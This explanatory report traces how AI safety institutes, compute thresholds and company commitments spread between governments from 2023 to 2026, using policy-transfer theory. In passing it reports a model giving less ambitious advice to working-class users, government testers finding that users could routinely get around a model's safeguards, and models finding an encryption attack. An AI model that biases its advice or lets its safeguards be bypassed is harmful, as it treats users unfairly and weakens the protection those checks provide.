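# How AI safety policy ideas moved between the US, UK and other governments

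## The three policy ideas and how researchers study policy borrowing

From 2023 onward, governments in Europe, North America and Asia adopted similar policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three ideas account for much of the similarity: state institutes that test advanced models, legal duties that depend on how much computing power a developer used in training, and safety promises by the companies that build the models. Observers disagree about how these ideas spread between governments, and in some cases about whether they spread at all. Political scientists have studied the same questions about pensions, smoking bans and privatisation since the 1960s, and their concepts and tests apply fairly well to AI.

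### The three ideas

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that all three had technical staff inside government, a remit limited to the safety of advanced systems, and no power to regulate. Their central activity is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to see, for instance, how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. When a government body does this before a model's public release, it is usually called pre-deployment testing, and an institute without legal powers needs the company's consent to do it. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues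 counted seven jurisdictions with a broadly similar body, but those beyond the first three were less alike. The EU's AI Office regulates a whole market, Singapore gave a new role to an existing research centre, and France's body covers innovation as well as safety.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies to a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, a good estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls between the two best-known thresholds. President Biden's executive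 order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk" and attaches extra duties to it. Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers partly because a developer can work out the number before training starts. However, computation is an input to training and only a proxy for what the model can do.

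A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government but is not legally required to keep. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made such commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for security risks before release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Because companies adopt these practices first, the practices can spread between companies without one government copying another. Their path into public policy is therefore harder to trace than that of institutes or thresholds.

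### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **April 2023:** The UK government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million.
- **July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
- **September 2023:** Britain renames its team the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its 10²⁶ reporting threshold.
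- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK and US announce their safety institutes.
- **February 2024:** Japan establishes its institute.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Singapore designates its Digital Trust Centre as its safety institute.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
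- **29 September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold.
- **November 2024:** The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first meets, in San Francisco.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit. Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
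- **2 August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start to apply.
- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, on frontier model safety.
- **January 2026:** South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
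- **2 August 2026:** Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins.

### Transfer, diffusion and translation

Policy transfer is the use of knowledge about policies or institutions in one place to make policy in another. The definition goes back to a 1996 article by David Dolowitz and David Marsh. In *Learning from abroad* (2000), they noted that several literatures were studying this process under different names. In *Policy transfer in critical perspective* (2009), Evans defines transfer more narrowly, as a conscious process that ends in action, so somebody must have done the transferring. Two countries' policies can therefore converge under the same economic pressure without any transfer.

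Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others will adopt it. Researchers typically plot adoptions over time and often find an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly with a few governments, speeds up, and then levels off. *Transferência e aprendizagem* ("Transfer and learning"), a review of the field, describes a further stage found in some studies, in which governments that have watched the results decide against the policy and some early adopters dismantle it.

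Diffusion research tends to treat a policy as unchanged when it moves between governments. Dissatisfaction with that assumption led to research on policy translation, the reshaping of a borrowed policy as it enters a new political setting. Stone (2012), in *Transfer and translation of policy*, observes that governments rarely copy legislation directly, and that intermediaries alter policies on the way. Local officials and courts keep altering a policy after adoption to fit it to what they already have. Stone adds that "knowledge transfer is more extensive than policy transfer", meaning that officials hear about far more foreign ideas than they enact. A record of meetings and briefings therefore shows that an idea was available, but not that it caused a law.

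### The questions Dolowitz and Marsh asked

Dolowitz and Marsh organised the study of policy transfer around a short set of questions. Benson and Jordan later used these questions to review the field in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* (2011).

The 1996 list of who transfers policy had six kinds of actor: elected officials, parties, civil servants, pressure groups, supranational institutions, and a mixed class of experts and policy entrepreneurs (people who invest time and reputation in getting a particular policy adopted). Later research added think tanks, consultants, philanthropic foundations and multinational companies. Nearly all of these appear in the history of AI policy, so the framework alone gives no reason to credit one kind of actor over the others.

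Governments can transfer "hard" elements, such as an institution or a legal instrument, or "soft" ones, such as a goal or a way of describing a problem. Transfer also includes negative lessons, where a government studies a foreign policy and decides to avoid it. Officials looking for policies usually search their own country's past first, then look to governments known for innovation and to international bodies.

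Governments borrow policies for reasons that range from free choice to compulsion. Benson and Jordan list dissatisfaction with existing policy, uncertainty, and the wish to legitimise a decision as voluntary reasons. At the other extreme, a stronger government or a lender imposes the policy. Many cases fall between the two. Evans describes governments that nobody forces to change policy but that feel pressure to, because they fear falling behind their neighbours. Singapore, South Korea and Malaysia changed policy for this reason as they watched Japan's economic rise.

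Dolowitz and Marsh distinguished four degrees of policy transfer, and Evans gives British examples that fit them. Copying means adopting a policy unchanged, as when Gordon Brown took the working families tax credit from the American earned income tax credit. Emulation means taking the ideas behind a foreign policy as the standard but leaving the details open, as when Tony Blair's government looked to the United States for its crime policy. Combination means mixing elements from several places. The New Deal for Young People drew on Australian, Swedish, Dutch and Canadian schemes, more than fifty American ones, and earlier British programmes. Inspiration is the weakest degree, in which a foreign example prompts new thinking but the resulting policy borrows little from it. For example, British health officials met the head of Formula 1 to ask what emergency departments could learn from pit stops.

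A borrowed policy can also fail, and Dolowitz and Marsh named three causes. Uninformed transfer happens when the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its original setting. Stone cites Jason Sharman's research on national blacklists of tax havens, in which overstretched officials cut and pasted from foreign models and copied the mistakes too. In incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out something that made the original work. In Stone's account, for example, countries waiting to join the EU passed laws to European standards but lacked the administrative capacity to carry them out. Inappropriate transfer takes a policy into a setting whose aims or conditions differ too much from those of the original. Sweden separated its railway track from its trains in 1988 and kept both in public hands, partly so that the state could pay for track on social grounds. Britain made the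 same separation in the 1990s but sold both parts to companies that had to earn a return, and the track company went into administration in 2001.

### Why one government follows another

Diffusion scholars have sorted the possible reasons into four mechanisms, which Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) set out in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* to explain the worldwide spread of markets and democracy in the late twentieth century.

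Learning means that a government changes its beliefs because of other governments' experience. In the ideal version, it assigns a probability to each view of what works and revises those probabilities as results come in from abroad, though it may still end up wrong. In practice, officials also take shortcuts, such as attending to the most striking success or to the people they already talk to. Simmons and colleagues suggest that an observable sign of learning is a measurable success in one country followed by adoption in others. This sign is hard to find when countries adopt a policy in quick succession. Japan founded its institute three months after the British and American announcements, too soon for anyone to know whether the model reduced risk, although Japanese officials could still have learned how to set one up.

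Under competition, one government's choice changes its rivals' incentives. If a country cuts regulation and attracts investment, its competitors have reason to follow even if they preferred the old rules. Economic equals exert this pressure on each other, and it should be strongest for policies that affect business within a few years.

In coercion, a powerful government, or an institution it influences, changes a weaker government's incentives through aid, trade, loans or threats. Simmons and colleagues also include softer forms, in which other countries coordinate around a large country's policy or that country's experts dominate the discussion. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher has to identify the powerful actor, show that it favoured the policy, and show how it applied pressure. Not all scholars count coercion as diffusion; Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus only on the other three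 mechanisms.

Emulation, the fourth, is adoption for the sake of resembling another government. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, call it imitation and explain the contrast with learning through two children. One sees somebody touch a hot burner and keeps away from it, having learned from the act. The other jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, and cares only about who jumped. (The word "emulation" thus has two senses in this literature. For Dolowitz and Marsh it describes how much a government took, and for diffusion scholars why it did so.)

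Shipan and Volden also showed that researchers can measure the mechanisms separately. They followed three kinds of antismoking law across the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and used a different measure for each mechanism. For learning, they tested whether a city became more likely to adopt a law as that law spread among other cities in its state. For competition, they looked at economic spillovers to and from nearby cities, and for imitation, at whether the nearest larger city had adopted the law. Coercion usually makes adoption more likely, but here they expected a state law, especially one that barred stricter local rules, to make a city less likely to pass its own. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and large cities learned more and imitated less than small ones.

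Researchers cannot repeat that design for AI safety policy because it needs hundreds of adopters and decades of data, and the first wave of safety institutes had three members. The design also relied on antismoking laws being widely recognised successes with few repeals, which let Shipan and Volden treat the chance to observe a law as a stand-in for learning from it. Researchers studying the AI policies have to trace individual decisions instead.

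### Why similar policies do not prove borrowing

Simmons and colleagues treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, the explanation that a researcher must first rule out. Governments often face the same shock at the same time, and similar administrations with similar advisers may well respond in similar ways. Their independent choices can then look just like borrowing. Anthropologists and political scientists call the difficulty of distinguishing the two Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that a custom found in several societies might have a common source, in which case the societies could not count as independent cases. Bennett (1997), in *Understanding ripple effects*, considered whether ombudsmen, freedom of information laws and data protection laws might have arisen independently in different countries. All three might have been by-products of a growing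 state or of democratisation, and would then have appeared in many countries whether or not anyone looked abroad.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares public registers and inventories of the AI systems that governments themselves use. Das and Guha recorded which of 23 kinds of information each one has fields for and calculated the share of fields that each pair had in common. They then tested whether registers launched within two years of each other were more alike than registers launched further apart. They found no significant pattern of this kind, but the registers did share a core of descriptive fields. Das and Guha point out that this core could come from diffusion, from similar administrative problems, or from the small number of categories available for describing an AI system. They argue that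 researchers need evidence of links between the adopters, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance, to identify a mechanism.

Two policies that look different may still be related, because translation changes policies and governments draw negative lessons from one another.

Four checks help to tell policy borrowing from coincidence. They belong to a line of research that includes Bennett's *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991) and Evans and Davies's *Understanding policy transfer* (1999).

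The first check is timing, because it can rule out borrowing. A government can only have borrowed a policy if it settled its own design after it could have known of the original. The relevant date is when officials drafted the policy, which may be months or years before it was announced. Passing this check proves little, since every later adopter passes it.

The next step is to look for a documented channel, such as a meeting, a seconded official, a shared adviser or a draft passed between governments. Evans asks researchers to identify the agents of a transfer and their beliefs, resources and role, but regards even this as necessary, not sufficient. Some channel nearly always exists between governments as closely connected as the British and American ones, so the useful evidence is that a particular idea passed through it.

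Similarities between two policies are better evidence of borrowing when the shared problem doesn't explain them. Any government worried about dangerous AI models might decide to test them, so the fact that two governments do is very weak evidence. Shared arbitrary details are stronger evidence, and shared errors are the strongest, as with the tax blacklists. Shared wording can also be evidence. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traced the British taskforce's definition of frontier AI, announced in September 2023, to a July blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Both describe models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Two teams are very unlikely to have written that phrase independently, so the match shows that the definition moved, but not how much policy moved with it.

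The last check is whether the adopter acknowledged the borrowing in a speech, memoir or official document. This is the most direct evidence but also the easiest to distort. Evans notes that governments sometimes turn to foreign models to justify conclusions they have already reached, so a minister who credits another country may be seeking political cover. Ministers also have reason to keep quiet about real borrowing if they fear being accused of importing foreign rules.

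There are four competing explanations for the spread of safety institutes, compute thresholds and company commitments. The first is that officials carried the ideas from one government to another, largely through summits and the working contacts that grew up around them. The second is that AI companies shaped what governments adopted. In its strongest form, this is a charge of regulatory capture, in which public policy is steered toward the interests of the industry it is meant to govern. The third is that researchers, think tanks and their funders played the leading part. In this view, they formed an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs and policy aims whom governments consult. The fourth is that governments acted for their own reasons and took from abroad only what suited their domestic politics, industries or international standing.

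## The case that officials and summits spread the ideas

The case that officials did the most to spread the ideas rests on a series of decisions that began in Downing Street in 2023. Over about six months, Rishi Sunak's government took up AI safety, appointed outsiders with the authority to act on it, and invited other governments to a summit. Ministers dislike arriving at a summit with nothing to announce, so its date became a policy deadline in several capitals at once. By the end of that period, Britain and the United States had both announced AI safety institutes, and 28 countries had signed a statement about frontier AI.

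### Sunak takes up the issue

Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, reports that ministers at first told existing regulators to use a light touch and did not regulate the underlying technology, and that ChatGPT then increased doubts about whether this was enough. In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning to the risks after a polite discussion of economic benefits. He also got each of them to agree that British officials could examine new models before release, which no other government had managed.

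On 7 June, while in Washington to see President Biden, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. On Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, he later called the May meeting the "particular moment that led to the summit". But according to TIME, he invited the three men to the summit during that meeting, which would mean the plan already existed. Sunak is clearly the initiator only in TIME's account.

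The best reason to credit Sunak himself with the summit is that no other G7 leader called one on the dangers of the most advanced models. ChatGPT had shocked every government, and the other leaders had discussed the technology with him at Hiroshima in May, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The shock alone therefore doesn't seem to explain his decision, though it remains unclear why the idea suited him.

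### Outsiders with the prime minister's authority

Sunak gave much of the work to people from outside government. In June he made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the safety institute. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and had delegated authority to make decisions quickly. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. The government modelled the taskforce on its own Vaccine Taskforce from the COVID-19 pandemic rather than a foreign example.

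Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology businesses, and chaired a public research funding agency. According to a TIME profile, he helped design the taskforce in spring 2023 and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. In August, Sunak appointed him as one of two representatives, or "sherpas", to negotiate the summit. The other, Jonathan Black, was on leave from the civil service and had been a G7 and G20 sherpa and a deputy national security adviser.

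They had little time. When Sunak named them on 10 August, the summit had no fixed date or guest list. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), it was also unclear who in government was in charge, what the meeting was supposed to produce and whether China could come. Formal talks with other countries and the leading companies began in early September.

The fullest source on what followed is the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), which Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, gave six days after the summit. Clifford said contact with the White House and the US Department of Commerce was "weekly, then daily". Mian said the summit had also set a milestone for the taskforce, whose researchers had to have findings ready to open each roundtable. One demonstration showed a model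 giving less ambitious career or life advice when it had cues that the user was working class. Some of the work had not been peer reviewed. Both witnesses were defending their own project, but the detail about unfinished research did little to help their case, and it shows that the deadline also affected the British government's own work.

### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They defined the frontier of AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. They named deliberate misuse and unintended control problems as the main sources of risk, singled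 out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies at home, which could differ with national circumstances and law. They said these policies should include, among other things, evaluation, safety testing and "relevant public sector capability", but did not mention computing power or commit anyone to founding an institute. Clifford told the Commons committee that the text was a communiqué and created no formal obligations.

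The Declaration's content was thin, but a wide range of countries signed it, including both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where governments had mostly discussed AI until then. The nine included China, Indonesia and Kenya. The summit gave these governments a channel they had not had before.

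On the second day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a meeting of ministers from all the countries, who backed a report on the state of the science led by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Sunak chaired a separate, smaller meeting of the G7, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and nine companies, where the companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford said in his evidence that the organisers had always planned the testing session for "like-minded" countries, because it depended on security cooperation that Britain did not have with China. About ten governments, not 28, therefore backed pre-deployment testing, the most concrete policy discussed at Bletchley. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had also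 joined the testing commitment, but Clifford's evidence contradicts this.

### Why the United States announced its own institute in England

The week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would set up the world's first AI safety institute. On 1 November, before Sunak had formally launched it, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told delegates at Bletchley that the US would set one up too. In a speech on AI at the US embassy in London the same day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether losing a health plan to a faulty algorithm isn't also an existential threat to an elderly person. Many took this as a criticism of the summit's narrow agenda.

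BNN Bloomberg (2023) concluded that the United States was reluctant to let a close ally lead on AI. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government in London, Gill thought that American assertiveness before the summit could have made Britain look lightweight, and that others had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leading.

There is also evidence of cooperation. Mian said that the Americans had confirmed their plan shortly before the summit, so the announcement did not surprise the hosts. The two bodies also shared a name, which suggests borrowing because the choice of name was arbitrary. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, welcomed the British institute in the same sentence that announced the American one, and promised a formal partnership between them. But she presented the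 American institute as a way to carry out President Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, and as an extension of the long record of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that would house it. She did not say that she had taken the idea from Britain.

American officials could not have learned from the British institute's results, because it had none. Hogarth had been in his post for less than five months. They could have learned the more modest lessons that a government could recruit AI researchers and that companies would agree in principle to outside testing. Rivalry better explains when and where Raimondo spoke. Neither learning nor rivalry explains why her department wanted to test models at all, since the executive order had already given it responsibilities for frontier AI. The United States would probably have built some testing unit at NIST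 without Bletchley, but perhaps later, under another name and without a British partner.

But rivalry does not count against the case for summits. A government that announces an institute to avoid being outshone by the summit's host is still responding to the summit, although nothing said there persuaded it.

### How the series passed to Seoul

Clifford counted the agreement to hold two more summits among Bletchley's main results. He was especially pleased that the next one would be held in six months rather than twelve, because new models were due in 2024 and Bengio's report had to be ready before the meeting. South Korea hosted that summit in May 2024, with Britain as co-host.

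Announcements again clustered around the summit. On the opening day Raimondo published a strategy for the American institute and said the institute would help launch a network of similar bodies, which would meet in the San Francisco area later that year, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Britain announced a San Francisco office for its own institute, as BusinessCloud reported, and sixteen companies signed safety commitments. Raimondo could have published the strategy in any week, so her choice of that one is fair evidence that summits work as deadlines.

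The evidence that summits create policies is weaker, because a deadline can also bring forward something that was coming anyway. Cuéllar credits Bletchley with spurring the American executive order, a G7 code of conduct and a United Nations expert panel, but shows only that they all appeared at around the same time. The G7 leaders had taken up AI before Sunak announced his summit, and Raimondo described the order as building on promises that American companies made in July.

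The founder of a summit series also has less control than the host of a single summit. Members of the Commons committee asked whether the meetings in South Korea and France would be about safety. Clifford replied that both countries had agreed to host on that basis, but that the decision was theirs. France chose to call its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit.

### Agreements between two governments

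Officials who work together on technical detail need a more permanent arrangement than a two-day summit. On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Raimondo signed an agreement between the British and American institutes. At the signing, Raimondo called it the culmination of the promise she had made at Bletchley.

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures. They planned to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, share information within the limits of law and contract, explore staff exchanges, and seek similar arrangements with other countries. Both governments declared that they wanted their work to become more alike, so readers don't have to infer borrowing from resemblance.

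The agreement led to joint testing. TIME reported that by January 2025 the two institutes had together tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude. They found that it was better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could routinely get around its safeguards. This gave officials in both countries the same evidence about the model, a closer connection than a shared declaration.

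Britain made a similar agreement with Canada in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, by which time it had had two prime ministers since Sunak. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers common technical standards, regular exchanges about the capabilities and risks of new models, and the sharing of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the two countries' intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The governments also said they were "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff exchanges would matter because much of the skill of testing a model is hard to write down and moves with the people who have it. But "exploring" commits neither side to sending anyone, and the British and American institutes had used the same word about staff in 2024.

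### Whether officials carried other people's ideas

The main objection is that officials spread policies that others had developed. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and wrote that its staff "helped sketch out the possibility of an AI institute" and argued for the scientific panel and the testing of models before release. All three were among the summit's main results. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, also proposed an elite public laboratory to develop ways of examining advanced models and work closely with companies, according to the forum post *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*. Think tanks have an interest in claiming influence, and Cuéllar does not say which officials took which advice. But Mian conceded the general point, telling the Commons committee that his department had been "definitely relying" on outside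 expertise, some of it from quite small organisations.

Officials depended on the companies too. After Sunak announced in June 2023 that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, his staff had to work out what the phrase meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to a full copy of it. The companies refused, and TIME reported that officials dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake. Clifford and Hogarth were also outsiders whom Sunak had brought in. Clifford told the committee that his shareholders were "not infinitely patient", and he returned to his company two days after giving evidence.

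Defenders of the official account can reply that many people offer advice, but only a government can turn it into an institution. Sunak's ministers gave the taskforce £100 million over two financial years and promised to maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. They gave its researchers priority access to a new supercomputer and put the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. They could also arrange tests that use secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which no think tank or company has. According to TIME, the British institute's budget was around ten times the American one's. The two institutes had the same name and much the same purpose, and their budgets differed so much because ministers and legislators made different funding choices.

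This reply explains the money and staff well, and it also implies that officials influenced the content, since they had to choose among many proposals. It explains the legal form less well. Sunak's government made a temporary taskforce permanent, and Raimondo put her institute inside an established agency, but neither gave the new body power to demand a model from a company. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". At the same hearing, Mian said the government had no current plans for a law on AI.

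## The case that companies shaped what governments adopted

The safety institutes and the company promises were both voluntary, so companies gained a working relationship with governments without taking on duties that a court could enforce. The case for company influence starts from this pattern. It holds that governments took up the versions of the three ideas that companies could accept and dropped the others, whether or not companies invented the ideas.

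Critics often call this regulatory capture, but capture requires more than influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers, so a company that persuades officials to adopt a good policy has not captured them. The term also covers two opposite complaints. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms want strict rules to keep newcomers out. In later versions, firms weaken the rules or prevent them altogether.

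AI companies had four main routes of influence: setting the agenda, supplying technical information, lobbying on particular laws, and controlling access to their models.

### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. Much of the evidence for it comes from May 2023. On 4 May, Vice President Harris and senior officials met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) listed Gina Raimondo, who announced the American institute six months later, among the officials. According to Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023), the group discussed openness about AI systems, how to evaluate them, and how to secure them against attack. All three subjects reappeared in the companies' July commitments.

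On 16 May, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability, safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. One senator asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency himself. (He said he loved his current job.)

Eight days later, Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. According to their joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary actions by the companies, international collaboration, and risks up to and including "existential threats". The three CEOs also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce. The statement was close to an outline of British policy for the following year, and Sunak issued it jointly with the heads of companies his government might have to regulate.

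In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research, identify good practice and share what they learned with governments. Only developers of frontier models could join. The forum let the largest companies present a common position on testing when governments had few testing methods of their own. An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it.

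The companies did not control the whole agenda. Britain had announced the taskforce a month before the Downing Street meeting. The White House said it had called its own meeting to underscore the companies' responsibility for making products safe before release, so by its account officials were pressing the companies. And Congress did not adopt the boldest company proposal of the month, Altman's licensing agency.

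### The dispute over "frontier AI"

The same companies helped popularise the term "frontier", which British ministers put in the name of their taskforce. The Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excluded every model its members were already selling.

Critics saw the focus on the dangers of the next model as a diversion because it gave regulators less reason to look at what present ones do to workers, tenants or people under police surveillance. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak that the summit was a missed opportunity and had left out the people most affected by AI. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues in an interview that chatbots and image generators drew attention away from military, police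 and surveillance uses of AI.

The defence is that the newest models differ in kind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of released models, and that those models spread quickly. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Critics can cite this as evidence of company influence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and later events have supported it. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that unreleased Anthropic models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

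So the term describes a real difference in risk, but it doesn't separate riskier models from safer ones well. A model stops being a frontier model when a better one appears, even though it is no safer than before. Safety advocates have also long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

The charge that it diverted attention fits some places better than others. Biden's executive order also dealt with civil rights and workers, and most of the EU AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. The charge fits Britain best, because its summit was largely designed to address frontier risks, though the British taskforce also demonstrated class bias in a model.

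### Supplying technical information

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make an industry prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, a large gap between what firms and regulators know, and resources concentrated in a few firms. The AI industry meets all three. Lawmakers who recognise that they don't understand AI turn to people who do, and those people have an interest in what the lawmakers decide.

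Companies can also choose what information to release. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned that OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies gave officials selected examples of responsible use. This is especially a problem for compute thresholds, because if a developer does not publish a model's size and the amount of its training data, outsiders can only estimate whether the model crosses the threshold.

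Some of the influence is less direct. University researchers often depend on companies for money and computing power, which can affect what they study. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise made offices less likely to attempt "the most extreme" forms of regulation. That could mean the experts served the industry, or that they spotted bad drafting.

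This route is plausible but poorly documented. The interviews describe a general dependence, but it's hard to infer from that which particular institute, threshold or commitment would have been different if officials had known more.

### Lobbying on particular laws

The record is much better for legislation, because lobbyists leave letters, registers and draft amendments. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of the 2023 total. One of their interviewees said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. These figures measure access but don't show what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

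Companies mostly asked for weaker rules in the EU AI Act. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. About a week after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman met Sunak and told reporters in London the same day that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark two days later. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

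Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said he lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. Another described industry attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. The companies won some concessions but failed to keep the most capable models out of the law. The Act that passed has an open-source exemption, but it does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and the threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

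AI companies got more of what they wanted in California. SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and would have allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic instead asked in July 2024 for specific changes, including the removal of a planned state agency and of most enforcement before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of these changes in August, and Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it.

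Anthropic's amendments are some of the clearest evidence of company influence in this history, because a matching change in the bill followed the company's written request. The veto is harder to interpret. Newsom did what most of the companies wanted, but his stated objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. That objection would apply to any compute threshold, including ones that companies had accepted elsewhere.

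### Controlling access to models

A company that owns a model can decide who examines it, when, and how closely, unless a law requires otherwise. The safety institutes, for example, have relied on company consent. This pattern continued into 2026. In September, Anthropic chose to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, which gave them a much closer view than most testers had had (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

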